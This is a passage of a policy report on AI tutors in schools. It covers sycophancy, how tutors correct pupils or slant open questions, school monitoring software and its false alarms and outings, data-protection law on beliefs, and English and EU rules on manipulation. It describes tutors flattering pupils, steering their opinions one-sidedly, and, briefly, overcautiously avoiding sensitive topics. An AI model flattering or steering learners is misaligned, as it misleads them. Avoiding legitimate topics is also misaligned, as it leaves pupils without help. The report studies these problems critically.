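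Among participants who used GPT-5.1 with its ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, and the group became about as overconfident as the one whose chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. When the examples were random even numbers unrelated to the participant's guess, 29.5% found it. More people dropped out of that group, so the comparison is not perfect.

The researchers also tried examples chosen to contradict each person's guess, and only 14.1% of the people given them found the rule. Contradicting a pupil on purpose may therefore help her less than showing her a fair range of cases. If a pupil thinks that strict schools get better results, the tutor should look for a representative set of studies, including those that support her view. Searching for counterexamples would make what she sees depend on her guess, just as searching for confirmation would.

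### Correcting errors and challenging opinions

England's standards for AI products in schools already rule out flattery, but a tutor that gives no compliments can still agree with everything a pupil writes. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots about two standard deviations higher than other chatbots for uncritical agreement, but only about half a standard deviation higher for excitement. A tutor can be warm while still correcting a pupil.

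When a pupil makes a factual mistake, the tutor should find the idea behind it and start from what she has right. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) sets out similar criteria for maths tutors, and adds that they should not invent errors in correct work. If a pupil thinks summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun, the tutor might write: "It makes sense that being closer to a fire makes you warmer. But it's summer in Australia when it's winter in England. Could distance explain that?" If she is stuck, the tutor should tell her that the Earth's tilt is the cause. She should not leave thinking her first answer was "basically right".

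When the learner gives an opinion, the tutor has no correct answer to bring her back to, so it should raise the strongest objection to whatever she thinks, as in the procedure for open questions. It can also tell her what is good about her reasoning, provided it would say the same about equally good reasoning on the other side. A useful comment would be "You've explained why work and voting are connected" rather than "What a mature view!"

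The table shows how a tutor could respond when a pupil resists a correction about the seasons or an objection to her view that people should vote at 16.

| What the pupil says | Cause of the seasons | Voting at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| "My notes say I'm right." | Ask what the notes say and explain the conflict, but keep the correction unless they reveal a mistake in it | Treat the notes as one set of reasons and ask how they answer the objection |
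| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong." | Tell her that many people make this mistake, then repeat the correction just as clearly | Tell her that an objection doesn't prove her wrong, and let her stop there if she wants |
| She offers a new argument | Answer it, and withdraw the correction if she has shown that the tutor was wrong | Tell her what it adds and whether it answers the objection |

On both questions, the tutor should respond to reasons, not insistence. It may end the conversation about the seasons only after clearly stating the right answer, but it can end the conversation about voting with the pupil holding either view.

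Challenging pupils' opinions also has risks. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views shifted their opinions more than the other types of chatbot did. A tutor that raised harder objections to one side would therefore steer pupils. A developer can check for this by giving the tutor two pupils who hold opposite views for equally good reasons, and asking teachers whether its objections to each pupil are equally hard.

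Even if a tutor challenges every view equally hard, it could push pupils towards the middle or teach them that no opinion survives questioning. It should therefore stop after one or two objections, acknowledge good answers and let pupils keep firm views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) looked at 336 people's conversations and found signs that those with more extreme views dug in when a chatbot disagreed with them. That result is exploratory, but it is another reason not to keep pressing.

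When a pupil describes a personal conflict, the best way to challenge her view is usually to raise the other person's side. If she says her friend ignored her all day, the tutor can ask what else might have been going on for the friend before discussing whether she was right to be angry. But if she describes threats, violence or an adult who is hurting her, asking her to see the other side could make her blame herself. The tutor should instead tell her that it is not her fault and help her reach someone who can protect her.

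## Recording what learners think

An AI tutor can record what a learner says. That record can shape the tutor's later replies, and a learner who knows about it may stop asking certain questions. Schools still have good reason to keep some of it, because a pupil may tell a chatbot that she is in danger before she tells anyone else.

### One sentence through the system

Suppose a 14-year-old is using her school's AI tutor to write about a poem. She types, "I don't think I believe in God any more." The table shows what happens to that sentence in a typical system, though some products skip several of these steps.

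| Step | What the software does | Who could see the result | What they might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Saves the sentence with her account name and the time | Company staff, and school administrators if the product allows it | She lost her faith recently, and her family may be religious |
| Safety filter | Scores the message for signs of danger, such as self-harm | Usually nobody, unless the score is high | She may feel hopeless, because she wrote "any more" |
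| Learner model | Saves a note such as "not religious" | Company staff, and sometimes the pupil | She has a settled view |
| Teacher dashboard | Summarises the conversation or counts personal remarks | Her teachers | She is having doubts, or something personal is troubling her |
| Alert | Sends the message to an adult if the score is high enough | A counsellor or safeguarding lead, and sometimes company reviewers or police | She is at risk |
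| Retention | Keeps copies in storage, backups and emails | Anyone who gains access later, including hackers | What she believed at 14, even if she is now 20 |

The note in the learner model distorts what the learner wrote by recording her doubt, "I don't think", as a fact about her. If she had been writing a speech for a character in a story, the note would be entirely wrong.

Schools can lose control of what they record. In Vancouver, Washington, the school district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents saved by its monitoring software, according to The Hechinger Report. The documents included poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots, and were not password-protected. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 23% of teachers in a US survey said their school had a large-scale data breach in 2024–25.

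Even if a tutor stores nothing, separate monitoring software on a school laptop may still scan what learners type. GoGuardian (2025), which sells such software, announced that its Beacon product now checks pupils' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots for signs of self-harm or violence.

Pupils may not expect an AI tutor to record what they tell it. In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker cite a study in which 41% of children aged 6 to 10 believed they could trust an AI assistant with a secret. They also note that adolescents tell chatbots things they fear a person would judge them for. A teacher interviewed for *MinorBench* (2025) said pupils felt safe with a chatbot and asked it questions such as "How can you kiss a girl in secret?"

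### Fitting replies to a stored belief

A stored belief can steer a learner even if no one intends it to. A month after the homework on the poem, the 14-year-old asks the tutor why some people oppose assisted dying. The software adds "not religious" to the model's prompt, and the model leaves out the religious arguments as irrelevant to her. She may have been reconsidering religion that week, but she gets a narrower answer than a classmate would and has no way of knowing.

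Someone could also use the note to steer learners deliberately. If a company or school wanted to bring doubters back to the faith, the learner model would show which pupils to target and what had made them doubt. Personalisation has added little to AI persuasion in experiments with adults, but the AI models in those experiments were given only a few facts about each person.

Storing what a pupil knows is different from storing what she believes. If the learner model records that she adds fractions by adding the denominators, the tutor can give her another sum and update the record once she gets it right. The tutor has no similar test for whether she still doubts God, and no teaching reason to keep checking.

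A tutor may not need to know a pupil's religion to be considerate, though a company might argue that knowing it helps. For instance, a Muslim pupil who doesn't want maths problems about sharing bacon could choose to avoid certain foods in her settings, and the tutor would not need to record or guess why.

### School monitoring software

Most evidence on how recording affects pupils comes from software that American schools use to monitor pupils' laptops and accounts. One of the largest suppliers, Gaggle, covers about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. According to the Hechinger Report, its algorithm scans what pupils write or search for, at any hour, and sends screenshots of anything worrying to human reviewers. If the reviewers think it may be serious, the company alerts the school. If the company sees imminent danger and nobody at the school answers, it may ask the police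 to check on the pupil.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online for schools. Twelve said they monitored pupils round the clock and ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a human review team.

In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitored students' online activity, but half of parents said so. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continued outside school hours.

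### False alarms and exposed pupils

Many alerts turn out to be mistakes. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that more than 200 were false alarms about homework. One pupil said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

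Even an accurate filter will produce many false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils send a million messages a year and 100 of them show real danger. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts would be right. A school could set the filter to flag fewer messages, but the filter would then miss more pupils in danger.

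A false alarm may lead only to a short chat with a counsellor, but some have had much worse consequences. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which Gaggle flagged. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended.

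Schools often use monitoring for discipline as well as care. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, 78% of teachers at monitored schools said the software had flagged pupils for disciplinary action, and 54% said it had led to referrals to a counsellor or similar adult.

Monitoring can also reveal things a pupil has chosen not to tell anyone. In the same survey, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said the software had outed them or someone they knew, meaning it had revealed their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Among all students at monitored schools, 13% said it had outed them or an LGBTQ+ student they knew (Education Week, 2022). These figures don't show how often outing happens, because many students may know about the same case.

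In Vancouver, saved screenshots potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family, and the board later stopped using Gaggle. Some software has made outing more likely by treating words such as "gay" and "queer" as risk factors, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022).

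The same thing could happen with faith or politics. Student Privacy Compass warns that self-harm monitoring can expose pupils' religious beliefs and political affiliations. If the 14-year-old's sentence about God triggered an alert and a counsellor rang her parents, they could learn about her doubts before she was ready to tell them.

### Whether watched pupils stop asking

Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or searches because someone may be watching. This effect could steer an AI tutor's pupils even if every reply were fair. A pupil who is afraid to ask about her religious doubts hears only the views already around her, so fear influences her belief without giving her a reason to believe or disbelieve in God.

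Many pupils say that monitoring affects them in this way. In CDT's *Sustained Surveillance* (2021), 58% of students at monitored schools agreed that they did not share their "true thoughts or ideas" online because of the monitoring, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. A year later, about half agreed with the first statement. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, told reporters that she was "too scared to be curious" and stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

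These are self-reports, which can be wrong in either direction. "More careful" might also mean a pupil has stopped looking for games during maths. In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, 71% believed the government monitored Muslims' internet use, but 89% said they had not changed what they did online. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* points out that people do not always answer such surveys truthfully.

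*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, summarises two studies of how the general public's behaviour changed after June 2013, when the world learned how much internet traffic America's National Security Agency was collecting. Jonathon Penney found that fewer people visited 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a drop in Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. Neither study relied on people's memories, but other events could have contributed to the changes.

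Festic and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 827 Swiss internet users aged 16 and over. Every three days for six weeks, participants saw a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, the researchers randomly chose whether both mentioned the tracking of people's data. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, and its tracking version covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because of those bans.

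After reading about tracking, people felt slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of searching for information on the topic and pasting in a result fell by about 13%, and their odds of answering a personal question fell by about 23%.

The experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, but it leaves some doubt about why people held back. The tracking articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. The articles may have discouraged people in other ways, such as by describing a specific danger. People who happened to see more tracking articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than those who saw fewer. But everyone saw quite a lot of them, so this was a weak test of whether the effect builds up.

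It is also unclear whether adolescents react more strongly to surveillance than adults. Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) reports that Penney's later survey of more than 1,200 American adults suggested younger people might, but its questions were about hypothetical situations. Festic and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on age.

Monitoring therefore seems likely to stop some pupils from asking some questions, but none of these studies counted the questions that pupils no longer ask a tutor. The number could be small, because most homework is not sensitive. But pupils are most likely to hold back questions about faith, sex, politics and trouble at home, and they may have few other people to ask about these subjects.

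Gaggle's chief executive argues that school computers are the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration. That is reasonable for pupils who have their own phone or laptop. It is less helpful to pupils who have only school devices, because they have nowhere else to explore, and O'Daffer and colleagues note that these pupils are monitored more heavily.

### What monitoring can catch

The case for monitoring is that what pupils write can show they are in danger. One pupil in Vancouver asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" A counsellor there said the monitoring software's alerts were good at catching suicide risk and self-harm, and that families often had not known. But the counsellor also said pupils found ways around the software once they knew it was flagging them.

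A middle school pupil near Seattle, possibly a victim of trafficking, used the monitoring to ask for help. Susan Enfield, who ran the school district, said the pupil knew someone on staff was reading the messages. Someone who can't safely make a phone call may still be able to type a sentence in a school document.

Officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle, despite its false alarms, has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. School staff also told researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, about at-risk pupils whom other programmes would have missed, K-12 Dive reports.

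Showing that monitoring saves lives overall is much harder. In 2023, RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint from April 2025, compared 65 American counties where schools kept using Beacon with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon.

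That is encouraging, but the schools chose to buy the software. They may also have hired more counsellors or been in places that recovered better from the pandemic. The paper adjusts for population and regional differences but, by its own account, still provides little evidence about cause.

Companies' own counts of lives saved are weaker evidence. GoGuardian says Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm", but according to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students it alerted schools about. Gaggle once claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in a year, a figure based on school districts' reports and on flagged writing that contained a clear suicide plan (Education Week, 2021). A count of alerts cannot show how many students would have died without them, though some may well be alive because of an alert.

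If a pupil tells a tutor that she plans to kill herself tonight, an adult should know. Schools don't need proof of a 26% effect to act on a message that clear. This justifies checking what pupils write for signs of danger, but it doesn't justify keeping a record of everything else they believe.

### England's monitoring clauses

England's standards for AI products in schools are meant to combine monitoring with privacy. The January 2026 version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, is mainly for companies that supply schools. The standards are non-statutory (Chantler-Hicks, *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*), so a company does not break the law merely by falling short of them. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, justified the new mental health clauses by pointing to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm.

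Under the standards, a product used by pupils should:

- record their prompts and its own responses
- alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or says something that suggests a safeguarding problem
- detect signs of distress, including "negative emotional cues", mentions of depression or anxiety, and spikes in use at night
- report each pupil's level of personal and emotional engagement to teachers, "without directly disclosing the content of these inputs"
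- remember what a pupil types only if it is directly relevant to her learning or needed for monitoring
- store the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, let only authorised staff see it, and use it for nothing else.

The first and last of these are hard to satisfy together, because a full record of every conversation is about as much data as a tutor could collect. A company can satisfy both by keeping the full record briefly and then deleting whatever safeguarding does not require, but the standards set no deadline for the deletion. A cautious company could keep everything for years in case someone asked for it.

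Hiding the content of personal messages may also protect pupils less than it seems to. The standards call for reports on the "nature" of each pupil's engagement as well as its level. If the dashboard shows that a pupil sent many personal messages during homework on a religious poem, her teacher can guess what they were about.

The signs of distress are broad too. A pupil who is losing her faith may be sad, write late at night and worry about her family, and still be in no danger. The standards allow a gentler response, such as pointing her to a support page, but a company that fears missing a suicide will probably send an alert anyway.

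The ban on other uses does the most to prevent steering, because it bars a company from adding safeguarding data to a pupil's learner model. But the company could still argue that her religion is "directly relevant" to her learning because it helps the tutor choose examples. The standards would be clearer if they ruled out storing beliefs to choose examples.

### Data laws that cover beliefs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU give special protection to data about political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may not use this "special category" data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent.

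Guesses about a learner's beliefs can also count as special category data. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special category data. The UK regulator takes a similar view in its guidance when an organisation sets out to infer such information. The rule would still apply to a company that recorded "prefers secular examples" to mean that a pupil was an atheist.

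It is less clear whether moral views count as philosophical beliefs under data law. In 2020 an English employment tribunal decided that ethical veganism was a philosophical belief under equality law. Data law uses the same phrase, so a pupil's firm conviction that eating animals is wrong might also qualify, though a passing remark that meat is "probably fine" might not. An AI tutor cannot easily distinguish convictions from passing remarks in what it records.

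Under a safeguarding exception in UK law, an organisation may use special category data without consent if it needs the data to protect a child from harm and has a good reason for not obtaining consent. That could cover an alert about a pupil whose father threatens her for leaving the family's religion, but it would not cover a note that helps the tutor choose arguments she will like.

The UK's Children's Code adds rules for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Services should collect only the data they need and keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to use it. They should also tell a child clearly when someone is monitoring her. The code covers a tutor that a company offers directly to children, but it may not cover one that the company runs purely on a school's instructions. The GDPR would still apply in that case.

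American federal law gives less special treatment to beliefs. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents the right to see their child's education records and some control over who else sees them. Schools can still share records with their contractors, including monitoring companies. If the company behind an AI tutor stores the note "not religious" about a pupil on the school's behalf, that note may be part of her education record, and her parents could ask to read it.

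A related law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, restricts school surveys and evaluations that reveal pupils' political or religious beliefs. Congress wrote it with questionnaires in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a belief that a pupil volunteers to a chatbot.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial services that collect personal information from children under 13, so it would not protect the 14-year-old. Companies generally need a parent's consent first, though regulators have let schools give it when the data is used only for education. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, must have a written policy on when they will delete it, and need separate consent to share it with others for purposes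 such as training AI.

The amended COPPA rules do not list beliefs as a protected category. The Federal Trade Commission also declined to add inferred data to its definition of personal information, although an inference that a company attaches to a child's account may still be covered. An American company could therefore comply with COPPA while keeping a note about an 11-year-old's religion for as long as it had a stated reason.

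### A design that alerts without profiling

A tutor can check for danger without keeping a record of the learner's beliefs. The design below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Check each message as it arrives. The filter looks for self-harm, abuse, exploitation and threats of violence. Religion, politics, sexuality and moral views are not categories, and words such as "gay" or "atheist" do not raise the score by themselves.
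2. Ask the pupil, if there is time. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that does this. It tells the pupil it is concerned that she is at risk of serious harm and asks whether it got that right. If she says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. If she confirms a severe risk, it directs her to a hotline and alerts school staff. When the danger looks immediate, the tutor should alert someone whatever she answers.
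3. Send only what the adult needs. The school's safeguarding lead gets the worrying message and enough context to understand it, not the whole conversation. The alert mentions a belief only if it is part of the danger.
4. Keep alerts separate. The tutor cannot read them when it writes later replies, and the school cannot use them for discipline. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* suggests similar limits for a tool that predicts suicide risk, whose results would stay out of pupils' official records.
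5. Limit the learner model to a fixed list. It can hold skills, reading level, accessibility needs and settings the pupil has chosen. It has no space for free-text notes, so the software has nowhere to write "not religious".
6. Delete ordinary conversations soon, perhaps after 30 days. Until then, staff can open one only for a recorded reason, and teachers cannot browse them.
7. Tell the pupil beforehand. A short notice could read: "A computer checks your messages for signs that someone is in danger. If it finds any, an adult at school may read them. Your teacher can't read your other chats."

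Teachers would lose little from the limits on browsing. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), teachers preferred flags and summaries to checking every conversation, and one warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times."

The 14-year-old's original sentence would not trigger an alert under this design. The tutor could discuss her doubts in that conversation, and the software would delete the text within a month without adding anything to her learner model.

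Suppose a learner writes, "I don't believe in God any more, and my dad will hurt me if he finds out." The safeguarding lead needs to see the whole message. If the alert left out her loss of faith to protect her privacy, the lead might ring her father to discuss the alert and put her in danger. The lead also needs a clear warning not to contact him before speaking to her.

### What the design costs

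The main drawback is that the tutor will miss some pupils whose danger shows only over time. A sad message repeated every night for six weeks may mean much more than one sent once. The software could keep a separate count of possible warning signs for the safeguarding lead, without including the text of the messages. But that count would be sensitive information about a pupil's mental health, and it would sometimes be wrong.

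Political violence raises a similar problem. English schools have a legal duty to help prevent pupils from being drawn into terrorism, and a pupil may move towards it gradually without ever making a threat. A tutor that keeps no record of pupils' political views would not detect that change. It could still send an alert when a pupil praises an attack or asks how to join a violent group, but it would leave adults who know the pupil to notice the earlier signs. That seems better than keeping a file on every pupil's politics, although some warnings will come later or not at all.

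The tutor would also be less useful for discussions that continue over several sessions. A pupil who spent an hour on the ethics of eating meat in September would have to explain her view again in November. This would be inconvenient, but it would give her a chance to say what she thinks now. She could also save her own notes and paste them in when she wanted to continue.

Deleting conversations makes it harder to find out whether the tutor is steering pupils. If a parent complains in March about something the tutor wrote in January, the record may be gone. Developers can test for slant with scripted pupil messages, and schools can ask some families for permission to keep a sample of real conversations with the names removed. But families who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a long conversation can identify a pupil even without her name.

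Pupils might still feel watched under this design, because a computer reads every message and an adult may see some of them. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), students worried about the pressure of AI monitoring and judgement in class, while some teachers thought it would cause little trouble where pupils already trusted the teacher. A clear notice might reassure pupils by telling them what the school cannot see, or it might remind them to be careful. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour, but this is only indirect evidence about the effect of a notice beside a chat box.

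The promise in the notice also has to be true of the whole device. If the school runs Beacon or Gaggle on the same laptop, that software may save the sentence about God even though the tutor deletes it. The school would have to apply the tutor's limits to that software too, or tell pupils plainly that their chats are less private than promised in the tutor's notice.

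## What existing rules require of AI tutors

Privacy law limits what a company can do with a learner's beliefs, but other rules govern what its AI tutor may tell the learner. If a 13-year-old asks whether eating meat is wrong, hardly any rule that a regulator or court could enforce requires the tutor to give her more than one side. AI laboratories have set clearer rules on balance for their own models, but the laboratories themselves judge whether the models comply.

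### England's rules on manipulation

On 19 January 2026, the Department for Education added a section on manipulation to its standards for AI products in schools. Products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies" or exploit their users, and the section gives examples of both. The table applies the main examples to the question about meat.

| What the standards rule out | A reply that would break the rule | A slanted reply that might pass |
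|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and flattery | "What a brilliant, mature view!" | Raising no objection to whatever she thinks |
| Deceiving or misleading the user | "Scientists have proved that eating meat is wrong." | Several accurate arguments against meat and none for it |
| Absolute or unjustified confidence | "No reasonable person could defend eating meat." | "On balance, eating meat is probably wrong." |
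| Pressure to conform | "Most of your class has already given up meat." | "Many philosophers object to eating meat." |
| Guilt or fear "for motivational purposes" | "You'll be letting the animals down if you don't finish this task." | "How do you feel about an animal dying for a meal you don't need?" |
| Exploiting users for engagement or revenue | An advert for a burger chain in the middle of the explanation | A charity's arguments against meat, with nothing for sale |

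The loaded question about the dying animal is a borderline case because it uses guilt to change the pupil's mind, whereas the standards mention guilt as a way to motivate her. The department's list is not meant to be complete, so a strict assessor might still call the question manipulative. They might also decide that accurate but one-sided arguments are misleading.

Still, a company could reasonably believe it had followed every item while its tutor gave pupils only one side of the argument. The items concern how a product influences a pupil, and none requires it to present opposing views. England's law on political impartiality fills part of this gap, but it binds schools, not software companies. Whether an individual should eat meat may also not count as a political issue under that law.

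The words "or persuasive" could fill more of the gap. Read literally, they would bar the tutor from arguing for any conclusion about meat, but also from persuading a pupil that vaccines do not cause autism, which the department almost certainly did not want. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson said that the standards restrict "persuasive or exploitative design" and that children should not stay on apps longer than their education requires. She seems to have been thinking more about screen time than opinions.

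### Hints, attempts and "I think"

Under the English standards, a tutor should not give full answers by default. It should ask the pupil to attempt a first step or explain what she already understands, then offer hints and gradually add detail. It should show a full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt.

This is a sensible way to teach fractions. Asking for the pupil's own reasons first is also sensible on an open question, but a series of hints makes sense only if there is an answer for her to reach. A tutor that kept giving hints until she concluded that eating meat is wrong would be following the recommended pattern, but it would also be steering her.

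Under the standards, products should also report when a pupil accepts an automatic suggestion that fills in most of her answer, because the department is concerned that she is letting the software do her work. A suggestion of only a few words would not count, even though it could supply her opinion, as "is cruel" would if she had typed "I think eating meat".

Other clauses are meant to stop a product from seeming like a person. It should avoid "I think", names or avatars that suggest a personality, and phrases such as "You can trust me". Phillipson's reason was that machines that mimic human social cues can lead children to trust them too much and tell them too much.

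These clauses would stop a tutor from writing "I think eating meat is wrong" but not "Eating meat is wrong", which has no "I". Removing the first person could make an opinion look more like a fact. The clauses allow short, clearly framed role play when it has a teaching purpose. The department's example is language practice, but a tutor might also use the exception to let a pupil question an imaginary farmer and an imaginary vegetarian.

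Some clauses on pupils' social development would help with open questions. A product should avoid "persistent questioning" without a clear teaching purpose, which should discourage a tutor from raising objections until the pupil gives in. The product should also remind the pupil that AI cannot replace human relationships, for example by suggesting that she ask a classmate or teacher. If they disagree, she would see that the question is open.

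But products should also avoid conversations with pupils about "personal or emotionally sensitive topics". If a pupil mentioned that she had stopped believing in God, a cautious company might have its tutor change the subject. That would avoid steering her but leave her without help, which is the kind of overprotection Zhao warns about.

### The force of the English standards

The standards are guidance, not law. In a written parliamentary answer in April 2026, the education minister Olivia Bailey said that the department "continues to encourage industry" to comply (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*).

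Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomes the standards because they reflect what pupils asked for in a consultation. He suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them, and points out that education companies often build on models tuned towards sycophancy and quick answers. Critics of the standards wanted legal duties instead. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, complained in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* that ministers had rejected calls for clear standards during a debate on a schools bill, and would only "consider consulting" on certification.

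Ministers went further on 10 November 2026, when the department published plans for a certification scheme that it would run itself. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the plans cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

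Certification would give the standards force, but it could also mislead parents. If assessors check only for the harms covered by the current standards, a tutor that always argues one side of open questions could earn a certificate, and parents might take that to mean the tutor is fair.

The department could reduce this risk without rewriting the standards. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, researchers working with the department ask for imagined conversations that show what the standards mean in practice. One could show a tutor discussing an open question and explain which replies would be misleading.

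It is less clear how much the government now wants pupils to use chatbots. A week after the department published its certification plans, the minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). Yet the department's own standards cover products including "personal tutors and chatbots".

### The EU's bans

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its main bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One bans AI systems that use "subliminal" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, and another bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A tutor breaks either ban only if it also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

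The bans suit AI tutors in one respect, which is that they do not depend on intention. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. The company could break the law without intending this if it could have expected the harm and did not take suitable steps to prevent it. A company therefore could not defend a manipulative tutor just by pointing out that nobody wrote the slant into the system prompt.

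The condition about behaviour is harder to meet. If a tutor only changes a pupil's mind about meat, it has not yet changed her behaviour. If she also stops eating meat, her behaviour has changed, but a well-planned vegetarian diet would not harm her. The guidelines also exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban.

The harm must also be significant, and the Commission mainly means physical, psychological and financial harm. It adds that harm that is minor for most people may be significant for children, and that small effects can accumulate. But it expects the effect on each individual to be material. A slant that shifted a million pupils' opinions very slightly would probably not count as significant harm, even if the total effect on a country's politics was large.

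The bans could still apply to a conversation about meat if, for example, a tutor played on an anxious pupil's guilt about animals until she ate so little that she became ill. The tutor would have exploited a weakness connected with her age, changed her behaviour and seriously harmed her. But EU law on manipulation gives her little protection against a calm, one-sided explanation, which is the more ordinary case.

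Another ban stops schools and workplaces from using AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. The ban would stop a school's tutor from using a webcam to infer which argument upset a pupil most, but not from inferring this from what she types.

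Similarly, the Act forbids systems that sort individuals by their political opinions or religion only if they use biometric data to do so. A tutor that worked out a pupil's religion from her essay would not break this ban, although data protection law might apply.

### When a tutor counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that may be sold but face stricter duties. In education, it includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Here "steer" means directing a pupil's studies, such as choosing which unit she takes next, not influencing her opinions.

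Whether a tutor is high-risk depends largely on whether teachers use its output to decide grades. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on pupils' strengths and weaknesses, which is high-risk because teachers also use its reports when they decide final grades. A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the pupil uses is not high-risk, and neither is a learning companion for neurodivergent pupils that only informs teaching.

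This makes sense for a law concerned with access to education and jobs, since an unfair grade can affect both. But the result is odd for open questions. Two schools could use the same tutor to discuss eating meat with 13-year-olds, and it could be high-risk in one school because the product also reports on pupils for their grades, but not in the other, where the company left the reports out, even if both conversations had the same slant.

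The duties include managing risks, keeping records, arranging for human oversight and considering whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. A company could test for political slant as part of this work, but the Act does not specifically require a tutor to present opposing views.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments passed in July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Guidance on which systems are high-risk was due in February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not come out until May.

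The amendments also made the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A national regulator normally supervises an education company that builds its tutor on someone else's model. Companies that break one of the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

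### AI laboratories' own rules

AI laboratories have written rules that deal with open questions much more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instructs them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, such as by emphasizing points selectively or leaving out relevant viewpoints. When a question has several serious answers, a model should by default describe the significant views fairly, without giving fringe positions more weight than they deserve. A model that followed this would give the 13-year-old the case for eating meat as well as the case against.

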